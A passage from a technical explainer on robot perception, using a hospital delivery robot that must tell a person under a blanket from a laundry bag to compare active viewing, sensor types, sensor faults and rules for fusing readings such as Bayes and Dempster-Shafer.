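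| signs, 5 trials each | weighs travel cost | 0.70 | 0.80 | 35 m |
| signs, 5 trials each | greedy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 103 m |

With so few trials, the differences for doors may be partly due to chance. For signs, the greedy robot made no mistakes but drove about three times as far. The planner that weighed errors against distance gave up accuracy to drive less, which followed from the penalties it was given for each. If a hospital sets the penalty for a miss too low, its robot will take too few looks.

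Teacy and colleagues found that this planner accounts for correlation among views it has already taken but treats future views as independent of one another, so it overrates a series of stops close together. Their method calculates the value of a whole set of future views at once. In their simulation, a drone using this method descended to view uncertain patches from a different height. Drones whose planners treated future views as independent mostly kept sweeping at the maximum altitude, where they could see the most ground.

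Some objects can be identified from only one side. In *Active Perception for Ambiguous Objects Classification*, Safronov, Piga and colleagues (2021) work with household packages that look identical except for a picture on one side. They score each view of one package by how closely it resembles the most similar view of the other, and train the classifier only on views with low scores. If the current view is ambiguous, the robot arm moves its camera to the least ambiguous position it can reach without a collision. It repeats this until the view is clear enough or no reachable position is better.

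A robot in a corridor may soon meet that last condition. In a corridor 2.4 m wide, a robot 0.6 m wide can shift sideways by at most 1.8 m. If the heap lies against one wall and the robot is 3 m away, moving from wall to wall changes its viewing direction by about 31 degrees. To see the far side, it has to drive past the heap, so it must come close before it knows whether the heap is a person.

### Asking a vision-language model

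The planners above need a model of each object from every side. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, which Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues published in April 2026, uses a vision-language model instead. Their robot, an arm on a wheeled base, checks simple facts before and after each action, such as whether a cup is on the table. It asks the model the same question in five wordings and takes the majority answer. If the answers agree well, it asks whether the view is good enough to judge. If they do not, or if the model rates the view inadequate, the robot asks the model which way to move (left, right, closer, above and so on), takes a new image and starts again. It stops after a set number of views.

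The robot completed 88 of 100 household tasks, such as storing firewood or cutting a lemon, compared with 76% and 69% for two other systems. Something unexpected happened in 72 of the 100 trials, such as an object dropping from the gripper, so the checks were often needed. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of looking again, because the systems also differed in how they planned and recovered from errors. A narrower test compared two ways of choosing views on the same robot. Visiting a fixed set of positions took 4.35 views on average, and Oloo and colleagues report that following the model's suggestions took fewer.

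The method's weak point in the corridor is its test for whether to look again. All five wordings of the question are about the same image, so the same misleading details can affect every answer. If the model takes the blanket for laundry, it may well answer "no person" five times and rate the view as sufficient, and the robot never moves to a new viewpoint. The method is better suited to doubts that produce inconsistent answers, such as those about a cup half hidden behind a bowl. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring a second viewpoint for every heap large enough to be a person, even when the answers agree.

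### Two robots that look for fallen people

The robot in *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* uses a depth camera, which measures distances instead of colours, so it also works in dim rooms. The software divides the points near the floor into small patches and uses each patch's shape to classify it as part of a person or not. It then groups the patches that are probably part of a person and classifies each group as a whole.

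In a room that was not in the software's training data, detection from single views had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.74. The robot then rejected detections at positions where its map showed furniture or other fixed objects, which removed false detections such as a tree trunk that resembled a lying person. Precision rose to 0.92, but recall fell slightly, to 0.72, because the check also rejected some correct detections of people.

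Merging the views had a larger effect. The software groups detections within 1 m of each other on the map. It reports a person if a group has at least five detections from the past minute, arriving at one or more per second. On eight patrols through two rooms, with four people on the floor each time, the robot found everyone and raised one false alarm.

That is 32 successes out of 32. If they were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 9%. The merging rule works because a real person keeps producing detections while most false detections come and go, so it protects less well against an object that resembles a person from every side. It also does not require the five detections to come from different places. The detector handles almost eight frames a second, so a robot moving at 1 m/s could collect all five in less than a metre. The rule cannot help if the detector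 misses someone in every frame, as it might if a blanket hid the shape of the body.

Feilacher, Jakl and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Home Safety through Multisensory Robotic Detection of Fallen Persons*, took more care to avoid counting the same view twice. They fitted a robot vacuum cleaner with software that looks for people on the floor while the robot cleans or makes a special search run. The software retrieves an image every two seconds and discards it if it differs by less than 10% from any of the last 14 images it kept. On a search run, the robot drives to preset points and takes images in seven directions at each, so 14 images cover two points and show the floor between them from both sides.

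The software suspects an emergency if one of the 14 images scores above 0.91 for "lying person", or if two score above 0.85, so a weaker detection needs a second view to confirm it. On single images, the classifier had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.93. When the software suspects an emergency, the robot stops and asks aloud whether the person needs help. If it gets no usable answer after several attempts, for example because the person is unconscious, it alerts an emergency service and sends a picture of the scene.

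The published summary describes a six-month field study in which six people aged 60 to 80 each had the robot at home for one month, for a total of 184 days and 208 runs. The robot raised one false alarm, when a pile of clothing scored 0.91 as a person lying down and the resident was out and could not answer. Mistaking an object for a person is the reverse of the corridor error.

One false alarm in 208 runs is encouraging, but the study provides much less evidence about how often the robot misses people. The people it detected on the floor were residents and testers who had lain down on purpose. Feilacher and colleagues report that these detections were reliable and that many needed the second image. Nobody knows how the robot would have scored a resident who had pulled a blanket over themselves after a real fall.

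### When another look is not worth taking

Each extra look takes time. The door detector on the wheelchair needed about 4.5 seconds per image, during which the delivery robot would drive 4.5 m. Modern hardware is far faster, but the robot still has to move to get a new viewpoint, and it may block a nurse with a bed while it circles a heap. The time left before it must brake also limits how many extra looks it can take.

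Moving in for a better view can also disturb people. To see a face or a hand clearly, the robot may have to come within a metre of somebody who is lying down, cannot move away and may be confused or asleep. A planner that weighs only the information gained against the time taken will move that close whenever the information justifies the time. Designers have to add a penalty for closeness or forbid some positions.

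Privacy needs similar treatment, because the most informative view is often the most intrusive. A view of a face, of bare skin or through the open door of a patient's room can quickly show whether someone is there. Users of the vacuum cleaner could declare parts of their home off limits. Feilacher and colleagues also note that more frequent searches would find people sooner but probably make the robot less welcome. In a hospital, a depth camera could take some of the extra views, since it records shape without colour or much facial detail.

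Moving the camera does not resolve every doubt. Li and colleagues warn that a viewpoint that seems sensible may be unreachable, unsafe or uninformative. If the corridor is too dark for the camera, moving to the other wall won't help. If a blanket covers the person from head to foot, the camera will capture the same cloth from every reachable position, and the software may return "bag" each time. The robot should then leave the odds near the 18 to 1 from the first frame and keep the remaining 5% chance of a person in its situation summary.

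## Adding other cameras and other kinds of sensor

When the camera records the same cloth from every position the robot can reach, more images from it add little. A sensor that measures something else about the heap, such as warmth or slight movement under the cloth, may still distinguish a person from a bag. Designers can also add a second camera, on the robot or on the ceiling. Which addition helps depends on why the first reading was wrong.

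### How each sensor detects a person

The last column of the table assumes that it is night and that the person is completely covered and lying still.

| Sensor | What it measures | What it misses | What it would report of the person under the blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | Visible light | People in darkness, in glare or behind objects | "Laundry bag", or nothing if it is too dark |
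| Stereo depth camera | Distance, from the shift between two images | Plain or dark surfaces; distant detail | A low heap with gaps in its outline, or nothing |
| Time-of-flight depth camera | Distance, from the travel time of its own infrared light | Glass; very dark cloth; objects in strong sunlight | A long, low heap |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation from surfaces | People behind glass or thick cloth, or next to warm objects | A faintly warm patch, or nothing |
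| Single-plane safety laser scanner | Distance in one horizontal plane | Anything above or below the plane; glass | An obstacle, or nothing if the body lies below the plane |
| 3D lidar | Distance in many directions | Glass; very dark surfaces; thin objects between beams | A long, low heap |
| Radar | Distance, direction and speed, from radio echoes | Fine shape; motionless objects, if the software filters them out | A reflection, perhaps with a breathing movement |
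| Ultrasound | Distance, from sound echoes | Soft or slanted surfaces that return little sound | An obstacle of unknown kind |
| Touch-sensitive bumper | Contact | Everything it has not yet touched | Nothing until the robot hits the person |
| Camera fixed in the building | Visible light, usually from above | Areas outside its view; people in darkness | A heap, or the fall itself if it was recording |

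Time-of-flight cameras, many lidars and ultrasonic sensors all time an echo:

distance = speed of the signal × travel time ÷ 2.

Some sensors send out light or sound and time its return, so they work in the dark. Light returns from a heap 3 m away after 20 billionths of a second, and sound after about 17 thousandths. *Kamera, Lidar oder Radar* (2026), an overview on the German engineering site ingenieur.de, gives ordinary ultrasonic sensors a typical range of about 2 m. Lidar, which uses light, reaches much further, but its range is shorter for a dark blanket than for a white wall because the blanket reflects less light. In *How to choose the right perception for mobile robots*, Chen (2026) therefore advises buyers to look up the range for the surfaces and lighting they expect, not the maximum. Chen is an executive at Orbbec, which makes such sensors.

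A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions. Its software finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted, which engineers call the disparity:

distance = focal length × lens spacing ÷ disparity.

With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 6 cm apart, a point 3 m away shifts by 12 pixels between the two images, and a point 6 m away shifts by 6. A quarter-pixel error changes the measured distance by about 6 cm at 3 m, but about 25 cm at 6 m. In the dark, the software may find no matching points.

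A thermal camera works in the dark, but it measures the temperature of the blanket's surface, not the skin beneath. If the person has only just pulled up the blanket, its surface is still close to room temperature and may be cooler than laundry fresh from the dryer.

Radar is the only sensor in the table that could detect movement beneath the blanket without touching it. Much of its signal passes through dry cloth, and when the chest rises, the echo changes its phase, which is its position in the wave cycle:

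phase change = 360° × 2 × movement ÷ wavelength.

A 60 GHz radar has a wavelength of 5 mm, so a chest movement of 1 mm shifts the phase of the echo by 144 degrees. The robot has to stand still for this measurement, since at 1 m/s it moves 1 mm in a thousandth of a second. A breath takes roughly three to five seconds, so a ten-second measurement would cover two or three breaths. The software must also keep echoes from motionless objects. Many radar programs delete these to remove walls and furniture, and may also delete a person lying still.

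A touch sensor responds only on contact, which leaves the robot little room to stop. If its bumper can compress by 5 cm, a robot driving at 1 m/s has to brake at 10 m/s² to stop within that distance, which would throw its load forward. At 0.3 m/s, braking at 0.9 m/s² is enough. A bumper therefore protects people mainly when the robot is already moving slowly.

A ceiling camera may have recorded the person walking, falling and pulling up the blanket before the robot arrived, which no sensor on the robot could have done. The hospital would have to install such cameras along the whole route, connect them to the robot and justify the constant filming.

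### What a second sensor can correct

If the designers can add one device to the robot's camera, they could put an identical camera beside it, a second camera elsewhere, or a thermal camera or radar beside it. The next table assumes that both cameras run the same recognition software.

| Cause of the error | Identical camera beside the first | Camera mounted elsewhere | Thermal camera or radar beside the first |
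|---|---|---|---|
| One camera breaks or its lens is dirty | corrects it | corrects it | corrects it |
| A bed blocks the view | rarely helps | often helps | rarely helps |
| The corridor is dark | no help | helps only if it has its own light | corrects it |
| The blanket looks like laundry | no help | helps if a hand or foot is visible from there | may detect warmth or breathing |
| Training images lacked covered people | no help | little help | helps if its own software can handle them |
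| A shared mount has shifted | no help | corrects it if the mounts are separate | no help |
| A shared clock is wrong | no help | no help | no help |

Adding an identical camera protects mainly against hardware failure, the kind of fault that performance levels describe. It does almost nothing to help the robot recognize a person under a blanket.

Hoseini, Blankenburg and colleagues (2019), in *Active Eye-in-Hand Data Management to Improve the Robotic Object Detection Performance*, measured how much a second camera in a different position helps a robot recognise objects. Their robot, a two-armed PR2, had to identify six kinds of object on a table. It always used a 3D camera on its head. For each object, the software divided the highest class score by the second highest. If this ratio was too low, the robot moved a camera on its forearm towards the object to get a side view, roughly at a right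 angle to the head camera's view.

| Objects | Head camera only | With a second camera in preset positions | With the second camera moved to the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully visible | 84.6% correct | 93.3% correct | 97.7% correct |
| partly hidden | 68.4% correct | 83.3% correct | 85.5% correct |

Moving the second camera eliminated 85% of the errors for fully visible objects and 54% for partly hidden ones. The researchers had placed barriers to block the head camera's view, but sometimes a barrier or another object also blocked the second camera's view.

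Before combining two readings, the software had to determine whether they came from the same object. It calculated where the centre of each object in the head camera's image should appear in the second image, then chose the detection nearest to that point. In 180 tests, 95% of these matches were correct, and most mistakes involved objects close together. If a real laundry bag stood next to the person in the corridor, a wrong match could add the second camera's "bag" reading to the evidence about the person.

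The delivery robot would probably not use its second camera under this rule, which calls for another view only when the top two classes have similar scores. The robot's classifier gives "bag" 0.97 and "person" 0.02, a ratio of almost 50. Here too, the size of the heap would be a better trigger.

### Adding a thermal sensor to a depth camera

An early experiment measured how much thermal sensing adds to colour and depth data. In *On the Use of a Low-Cost Thermal Sensor*, Susperregi, Sierra and colleagues (2013) fitted a wheeled robot with a Kinect (a games accessory that records colour and depth) and a cheap thermal sensor with only 32 × 31 pixels. They drove the robot through a factory and a science museum, recorded one set of images per second, and trained software to decide whether a person was in view.

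In the factory, the best classifier for each type of image was right in 91.8% of cases for colour, 92.9% for depth and 93.5% for heat. A decision tree that used all three reached 96.7%, with about half as many errors as heat alone. In the museum, colour alone scored 90.8%, heat 84.5% and depth 80.9%, and the best combination scored 95.0%. Sunlight in the museum's glass corridors may explain the poor depth result, because the Kinect measures depth with infrared light, which sunlight also contains.

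These percentages are less impressive than they sound. Only 301 of the 1,064 factory samples contained people, so a program that always answered "nobody" would have scored 72%. Susperregi and colleagues also tested on random portions of the same recordings they trained on. Images taken a second apart can be very similar, so the scores would probably have been lower in a new building.

The thermal sensor made its own kinds of mistake. Hot machines could look like people, and clothing could hide the warmth of someone facing away from the robot. Its image is also coarse, with 32 pixels spread over 38 degrees, so each pixel covers about 6 cm at 3 m and 12 cm at 6 m. At 6 m, a bare hand's warmth blends with the temperature of the floor around it. Thermal cameras with more pixels reduce this problem, but they can't measure skin through a thick blanket either.

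Susperregi and colleagues also warn against a common way of saving computing time, which is to search the thermal image for people first and use the colour camera only to check what turns up. The colour camera then reduces false alarms, but it can't recover anyone the thermal sensor has missed.

### Different sensors with the same weakness

A colour camera, a time-of-flight camera and a lidar are different kinds of sensor, but all three depend on light. At a clean glass door, most of the light passes through or bounces off at an angle, so all three may show an open passage. An ultrasonic sensor can detect the glass if the pane faces it. Ordinary glass blocks body heat, so a thermal camera can't detect a nurse standing behind the door, but it may record the reflection of someone in front of the glass.

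Darkness and the blanket affect different sets of sensors. Darkness disables the colour camera and an ordinary stereo camera, while lidar, time-of-flight cameras, radar and ultrasound keep working. The blanket mainly hides the body from sensors that measure outer surfaces, including lidar and time-of-flight cameras.

Designers therefore have to compare sensors for each cause of error, as in the table above. A lidar is a good backup for a camera in the dark but a poor one at a glass door. Researchers have also made physical objects that deceive a camera and a lidar at the same time.

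### Faults that leave each sensor looking healthy

So far, the sensors themselves have worked properly. In November 2026, engineers at the Politecnico di Milano classified the ways in which cameras, lidar and radar can go wrong. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* sorts the faults into five families by their origin:

- Hardware faults are damage or wear in the sensor, such as a cracked lens or an ageing laser.
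- Environmental faults come from outside, for example glare, dirt on the cover, or radio echoes that reach the radar by way of a wall.
- Calibration faults are errors in the settings that describe the sensor's position, angle or optics.
- Software faults arise in the sensor's built-in software, before any recognition program runs. They include late, missing and frozen frames.
- Synergistic faults combine causes from different families, such as a crack in the lens that lets in moisture.

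Using different kinds of sensor together protects fairly well against a single environmental fault. If the sun dazzles the camera, for example, the radar still measures distances. The paper argues that this redundancy can fail for calibration, software and synergistic faults, because programs that combine sensor data often assume that the sensors degrade independently and that their measurements are consistent with each other.

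A passing bed in the corridor could cause a calibration fault by knocking the robot's thermal camera and turning it 5 degrees. The thermal image would be as sharp as before and the camera's self-test would find nothing wrong, but at a distance of 5 m the software would place every warm spot 44 cm to one side. The person's warmth would no longer line up with the heap in the other camera's image, so the software might keep the label "bag" and treat the warm spot as a radiator. Giving one sensor more weight than the other would not correct the angle.

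A shared mount can make this harder to notice. If the bed bends a mast that carries both cameras, both turn by the same 5 degrees. Their readings are then both wrong by 44 cm but still agree, so a program that compares them finds no error. The robot would have to check the cameras against something off the mast, such as a wall that its laser scanner has measured.

Timing errors have a similar effect. The toolkit that accompanies the paper simulates delays of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for cameras and lidar, and up to 2 seconds for a slower radar. The delivery robot drives 80 cm in 0.8 seconds, so a reading that late can make the heap seem that much further away than it is. With the same delay, a nurse walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s would be 2 m closer than the reading suggests. While the robot is moving, a late sensor's readings conflict with the others, but if a shared clock puts the wrong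 time on all the readings, they agree on the wrong position.

A frozen camera may be the most misleading case. To simulate a camera whose connection has failed, the toolkit repeats the last good frame. If that frame shows an empty corridor, the recognition software can keep reporting "no person" with high confidence while the robot drives towards someone. A lidar with the same fault returns no points, which poorly written software could treat as free space. Software can catch both faults by checking time stamps and frame counters, and by treating missing data as unknown.

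In a synergistic fault, causes that may be harmless on their own do harm together. In daylight, the robot could detect that its thermal camera has slipped, because people in the colour image would not line up with their heat in the thermal image. In a dark corridor, it could not use the colour image for this check. Most of the combinations in the paper are plausible examples of this kind, which the researchers constructed from single faults. These examples do not show how often such combinations occur on real vehicles.

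The paper recommends health indicators for each sensor to detect hardware and environmental faults, comparisons between sensors to detect calibration faults, and checks of time stamps and frame order to detect software faults. It also describes an earlier method that uses the radar as a reference for finding errors in camera and lidar data, which works only while the radar has no fault of its own.

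The toolkit contains 94 routines that add faults to recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Most faults come in four strengths, from mild to extreme. The toolkit labels every altered frame with the fault and the affected part of the sensor, so developers can measure which faults their robot detects and how quickly. The toolkit processes the three kinds of data separately, so anyone testing a shared clock has to add matching delays to each. The strengths are not based on measurements of damaged sensors, and the toolkit does not cover ultrasound.

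### When one sensor drops out

Software that merges data from several sensors can come to depend on all of them. If it always had thermal images during training, it may have learned to find people mainly by their warmth, and may then do worse without the thermal camera than software that never had one.

Suppose the merged software misses 1 person in 1,000 when both cameras work, but 1 in 10 when the thermal camera is dead. If the thermal camera is out of order a fifth of the time, the overall miss rate is

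0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0208,

or about 1 person in 50. That is twice as many as the colour camera would miss on its own, at 1 in 100. If developers train the software to fall back on the colour camera and it then misses only 1 in 100, the overall rate drops to 0.0028. They can do this by switching off sensors at random during training, or by keeping a separate recognition program for each sensor.

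A thermal camera could well stay broken for that long if nobody notices. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that merging sensor data can hide the effects of a degraded sensor without identifying which one is at fault. The robot seems to work normally, so the hospital doesn't repair it, and the robot has no backup when the next fault occurs.

Road-vehicle researchers have built several benchmarks for degraded sensors, but these leave gaps for a hospital robot. According to the Milan engineers, existing tools for injecting sensor faults cover at most cameras and lidar together, and public recordings of difficult conditions mostly concern weather. Good performance in simulated fog does not show that a robot can cope with a bent mast. The Milan paper does not fill this gap yet, because it illustrates the faults on single frames and leaves measuring their effect on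 combined sensor perception to future work.

The tests by Hoseini and colleagues are a small indoor example of partial loss. When barriers blocked the head camera, its accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 10 points with the second camera in preset positions and by 12 with the moving camera. The second view only partly made up for the loss of a clear main view.

### Certified sensors in 2026

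The delivery robot also needs a channel that stops it in time whatever the camera software outputs. Safety laser scanners have long done this job, but they cover only one plane. On many mobile robots the scanner sits about 20 cm above the floor and misses objects 10 cm high, according to *3D Ultrasonic Sensing Technology Could Boost Robot Safety Performance* in Vision Systems Design. The article is by a co-founder of Sonair, a Norwegian company that sells an alternative, but the limitation follows from the geometry.

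On 30 June 2026, Sonair announced a safety certificate for the ADAR One, the first certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for protecting people near robots. Certified ultrasonic sensors for mobile machines already existed, but this one covers a field of 180 by 180 degrees, including the space above and below a scanner's plane. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* reports a range of 5 m, while Sonair's *ADAR One Technical Datasheet* (2026) gives 4 m.

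An ordinary ultrasonic sensor has one element and a field of view of 10 to 45 degrees, so it can measure how far away something is but hardly in which direction. The new sensor uses an array of tiny elements. Sound from one side reaches the nearest element first, and the software calculates the direction from the delays. To avoid confusing one direction with another, the elements can be no more than half a wavelength apart:

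343 m/s ÷ 80,000 Hz ÷ 2 = 2.1 mm.

Efficient elements for use in air used to be larger than this. Sonair makes its elements with chip-production methods, which allow much smaller parts.

The certification company exida assessed the sensor for performance level d. The sensor's probability of a dangerous failure is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than once in about 760 years of continuous operation. That is at most 15% of the upper limit for level d, which leaves the rest for the controller and brakes. All About Industries reports that exida also checked the sensor against the European Machinery Directive.

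Sonair gives a response time of 112 milliseconds, during which the delivery robot drives 11 cm. If it then brakes at 1 m/s², it needs another 50 cm to stop. It could therefore stop well within the sensor's range if the heap reflects enough sound. Soft cloth reflects less sound than a hard wall, so the designers should test this with real blankets.

Such a certificate covers whether the device detects specified test objects within a set field, under stated conditions and within a stated time, and how it responds to its own faults. In one test for radar devices that protect people, testers cover half the transmitting antennas with aluminium foil, and the sensor has to detect that it is covered (Texas Instruments, 2024). Other tests examine response time, position accuracy and interference from other radars.

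The certificate does not cover identifying objects. Sonair's *Your questions, our answers* states that its sensor "does not do object classification". The sensor would report both the person under the blanket and a full laundry bag as points on the nearest surface. The robot would stop for either one, preventing a collision, but nothing in this reading would make it call a nurse for the person.

Other companies are working on radar for the same purpose. *Der tote Winkel der Humanoiden* ("The humanoids' blind spot"; Stockhausen, 2026) describes Waveye, a Stuttgart company that has built an imaging radar into the chest of a humanoid robot. An imaging radar uses many antennas to measure direction more precisely than a simple radar, so it can produce a rough outline of its surroundings. Waveye wants it to help humanoids detect people reliably in factories and warehouses.

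The delivery robot would have two ways to detect an obstacle, a laser scanner and a 3D ultrasonic sensor. To decide whether the obstacle is a person, it could combine its colour camera with a thermal camera and a radar. If the person pulled up a thick blanket only a minute ago, the thermal camera may detect almost nothing. The radar might then be the only sensor with evidence that the obstacle is not a bag, and the robot would have to stand still for about ten seconds to collect that evidence.

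## Combining the readings into one situation summary

The delivery robot's colour camera labels the heap a bag, its thermal camera records a warm patch on the floor, and its lidar measures a long, low shape. Before the robot can weigh these readings, its software has to determine whether they come from the same object, a step called data association. If this step goes wrong, no voting rule can repair the result, because the evidence about the person has been assigned to another object.

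### Deciding which readings belong together

The software first converts all positions to one coordinate system, using the position and angle of each sensor. It then shifts them to one moment in time, using the time stamps and the robot's own movement. After that, it checks whether two readings are close enough to belong to one object. A common test, called gating, compares each difference in position with the error the software expects in that direction:

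score = (sideways difference ÷ expected error)² + (lengthways difference ÷ expected error)².

If the warm patch appears 12 cm to the side of the heap and 15 cm behind it, and the expected error is 10 cm in each direction, the score is 3.7. This is below the threshold of 11.6, which accepts 99.7% of genuine matches if the errors follow a bell curve, so the software treats the patch and the heap as one object. *Lightweight 3D LiDAR-Based UAV Tracking* (2026) uses a general form of this test in three dimensions, with a threshold of about 14.2. After a gap in the measurements, the expected error grows, so the test accepts matches that are farther apart. If a bed blocked the view in the corridor for two seconds, the software would therefore be more likely to accept a wrong match afterwards.

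Several readings often pass the gate. The software can then take the nearest one or use the Hungarian algorithm to find the set of pairs with the smallest total mismatch. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) describes a system that matches radar and camera detections this way.

Suppose a real laundry bag lies 70 cm from the person, and a passing bed has turned the thermal camera towards the bag's side. The warm patch shifts 44 cm, to only 26 cm from the bag. The scores are 19.4 for the person and 6.8 for the bag, so the software attaches the warmth to the bag. If the thermal camera detects warmth from 60% of people on the floor and 5% of bags, a warm patch favours a person by 12 to 1, and the lack of one favours a bag by 2.4 to 1. The wrong match replaces the 12-to-1 evidence for a person with 2.4-to-1 evidence for a bag, which shifts the odds against the person almost 30-fold.

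A wrong match can also spoil the alignment. *CLIFE* (2026), a roadside system with a camera and a lidar, calibrates itself by matching the objects that both sensors detect, so it needs no special targets. In *CoAnchor* (2026), which combines detections from different observers, removing one wrongly matched pair visibly improved the overall alignment. Leftover position errors there could produce duplicate objects and ghosts of moving ones.

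If the delivery robot's software can't match the warm patch to anything, it should keep the patch as a separate object. The summary then lists a bag and, next to it, something warm on the floor. This duplicate is a milder error than discarding the unmatched reading, which would leave the person out of the summary.

Even a simple vote depends on matching the sensors' readings. *Robot Workspace Monitoring with Redundant Structured Light Cameras* (Doran and Marti, 2014) proposed two-out-of-three voting for depth cameras around factory robots. The method divides the workspace into cubes, and each camera votes on whether a cube contains an obstacle. In tests with cubes 33 cm wide, the average position error reached about 5 cm. If two cameras place a small object 5 cm apart along one axis, their readings fall in different cubes in 5 ÷ 33, or 15%, of positions. The vote can then fail even though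 both cameras detected the object. One remedy is to mark both cubes as occupied when an object is close to the boundary between them. Larger cubes also help, but then each false alarm blocks more space.

Late data can do more harm than missing data. Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, tested a network for self-driving cars that merges camera, lidar and radar data. When the camera images were 100 milliseconds late, the share of pedestrians it found fell from 37.6% to 5.7%. Without any camera data, it still found 37.5%, because its training had included missing sensors. Adding a small amount of deliberately delayed data to the training raised the share found with late images to 34.4%. The researchers suggest using late data only up to a limit, such as 150 milliseconds. The delivery robot moves only 10 cm in 100 milliseconds, so late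 images would probably cause it to miss fewer people.

### What each level of fusion hides

Designers can merge the sensors' raw data, the features that neural networks extract from that data, or the decisions of separate channels. Each choice makes some information unavailable to later checks.

| What the software merges | What it gains | What later checks can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | All the detail, so faint signals can reinforce each other | Whether the sensors would have disagreed |
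| Learned features | Much of the detail, with less data to process | Which sensor caused the result |
| Finished decisions | Channels that work, and fail, separately | What faint signals each channel dropped |

*RadarXFormer* (2026) calls merging raw data highly sensitive to misalignment in position and timing, while merging detectors' decisions depends heavily on each detector's accuracy. According to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), developers often merge decisions in safety-critical driving systems because the system can keep working when one sensor fails.

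In the corridor, merging only each channel's decision could discard evidence of the person before the channels are compared. Suppose the thermal software gives the warm patch a 30% chance of being a person but reports people only above 50%. It sends "nothing", and the summary software cannot recover the 30%. Channels can avoid this by sending likelihood ratios instead of labels. A robot can also run a merged network for its accuracy and keep separate channels so it can still detect when they disagree.

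### Rules for combining the readings

From here on, this example assumes that the matching is correct. The front camera's software has produced three outputs from one image, using the full picture, an enlarged section and a brightened copy. Each output favours a bag by 9 to 1. The person has been lying there long enough to warm the blanket, so the thermal camera favours a person by 12 to 1. The lidar detects a long, low shape that fits a bag and a person equally well. The odds start even to keep the arithmetic simple.

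In a **majority vote**, the software reports the label with the most votes. Here three outputs are "bag", one is "person" and the lidar gives no label, so the result is "bag". Like any k-out-of-n rule, this ignores how strong each vote is. At the opposite extreme, the software reports a person if any channel does, which here gives "person".

**Product of likelihoods.** The software multiplies the starting odds by every likelihood ratio, as in Bayes' rule. Counting every output gives

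odds of a person = 1 × (1/9)³ × 12 × 1 = 12 ÷ 729,

or a probability of about 2%. If the front camera counts once, the odds are 12 ÷ 9 and the probability is 57%. The rule is exact when the readings are independent once the true label is fixed. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, make this assumption for the separate beams of a lidar. They note that it isn't exact, since neighbouring beams may hit the same object, but that it works well in many practical settings. Three versions of one photograph are a much worse case.

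**Averaging** takes the mean of the probabilities. If each camera output gives a 10% probability of a person, the thermal camera 92% and the lidar 50%, the average is 34% over all five outputs and 51% with one output per sensor. *Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (2020) cites a comparison by Kittler and colleagues in which averaging performed best. They attribute this to its lower sensitivity to errors in individual outputs. If an overconfident camera gives 0.1% instead of 10%, the product falls from 57% to about 1%, but the average only from 51% to 47%.

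Averaging also wastes evidence. If three independent sensors each give a 90% probability that an object is a person, the average is still 90%, while the normalized product correctly gives 99.9%. *Multi-hypothesis classifier* (2019) derives the averaging rule by assuming that readings hardly change the starting probabilities, which is untrue of any useful sensor.

Some designers give more weight to the more confident reading. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Multimodal Information Fusion for Role Recognition and Situation Assessment*, did this for a mobile robot that identifies which person in a scene has a particular role. The robot combines two estimates and gives more weight to the one with lower entropy. One estimate uses each person's distance from a relevant object, and the other multiplies evidence from the person's movements and whether they are holding the object.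 Both use the same detected outlines of people and objects, so one detection error can affect both. With the corridor's camera and thermal readings, the entropy rule gives a 55% probability of a person. If the camera's confidence in "bag" rises from 90% to 97%, that probability drops to 33%, because the overconfident camera gets more weight.

**Dempster-Shafer combination.** This method lets a sensor leave part of its support undecided. The camera might assign 8/9 to "bag" and 1/9 to "bag or person", while the thermal camera assigns 11/12 to "person" and 1/12 to "bag or person". Dempster's rule multiplies every pair of assignments and gives the product to whatever the two have in common:

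support for X = sum of products whose overlap is X ÷ (1 − K).

K is the conflict, the sum of the products for hypotheses that don't overlap. Here it is 8/9 × 11/12, or 0.81. After rescaling, "person" has 0.55, "bag" has 0.40 and 0.05 stays undecided, so the probability of a person is between 55% and 60%. But *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes the rule as one for independent, equally reliable sources. Counting the front camera three times, as if it were three independent sources, reduces support for a person to between 1% and 2%.

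### When Dempster's rule goes wrong

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, who imagined two doctors with contradictory diagnoses. In the corridor, the camera might assign 0.9 to "bag" and 0.1 to "rolled-up mattress", while the thermal camera assigns 0.9 to "person" and 0.1 to "rolled-up mattress". The sensors overlap only on the mattress, and the product of its two values is 0.01. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.99 as conflict and rescales the 0.01 to 1, so the combined result is that the heap is certainly a mattress, even though both sensors rated that unlikely. The result would be the same if both sensors had assigned the mattress 0.001 instead of 0.1.

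Multiplying probabilities has the same flaw, which is caused by probabilities of zero. If each sensor instead gives 0.89 to the object it rates most likely, 0.01 to the other sensor's most likely object and the remaining 0.10 to the mattress, the product rule returns 36% for the mattress and 32% each for the bag and the person. A robot should therefore never give "person" a probability of exactly zero.

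Other rules handle the conflict differently. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several of them. Yager's rule leaves 0.99 undecided among all three explanations. Dubois and Prade's rule assigns 0.81 to the pair that corresponds here to "bag or person", which is more useful because the robot then knows which two explanations it still has to tell apart. Philippe Smets proposed keeping the conflict without rescaling, since it may mean that the right explanation is not on the list.

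Researchers still disagree about whether Zadeh's example discredits Dempster's rule. Rolf Haenni defended the rule by changing the model, for instance by letting a patient have more than one of the illnesses. *DSmT* argues that this is no longer Zadeh's problem. Common advice is to check the level of conflict before using the result, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that no theory determines beforehand when to trust the result. The corridor example supports this objection, because the conflict between the camera and the thermal camera is already 0.81 even though the combined result is reasonable.

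### Cautious rules and shared evidence

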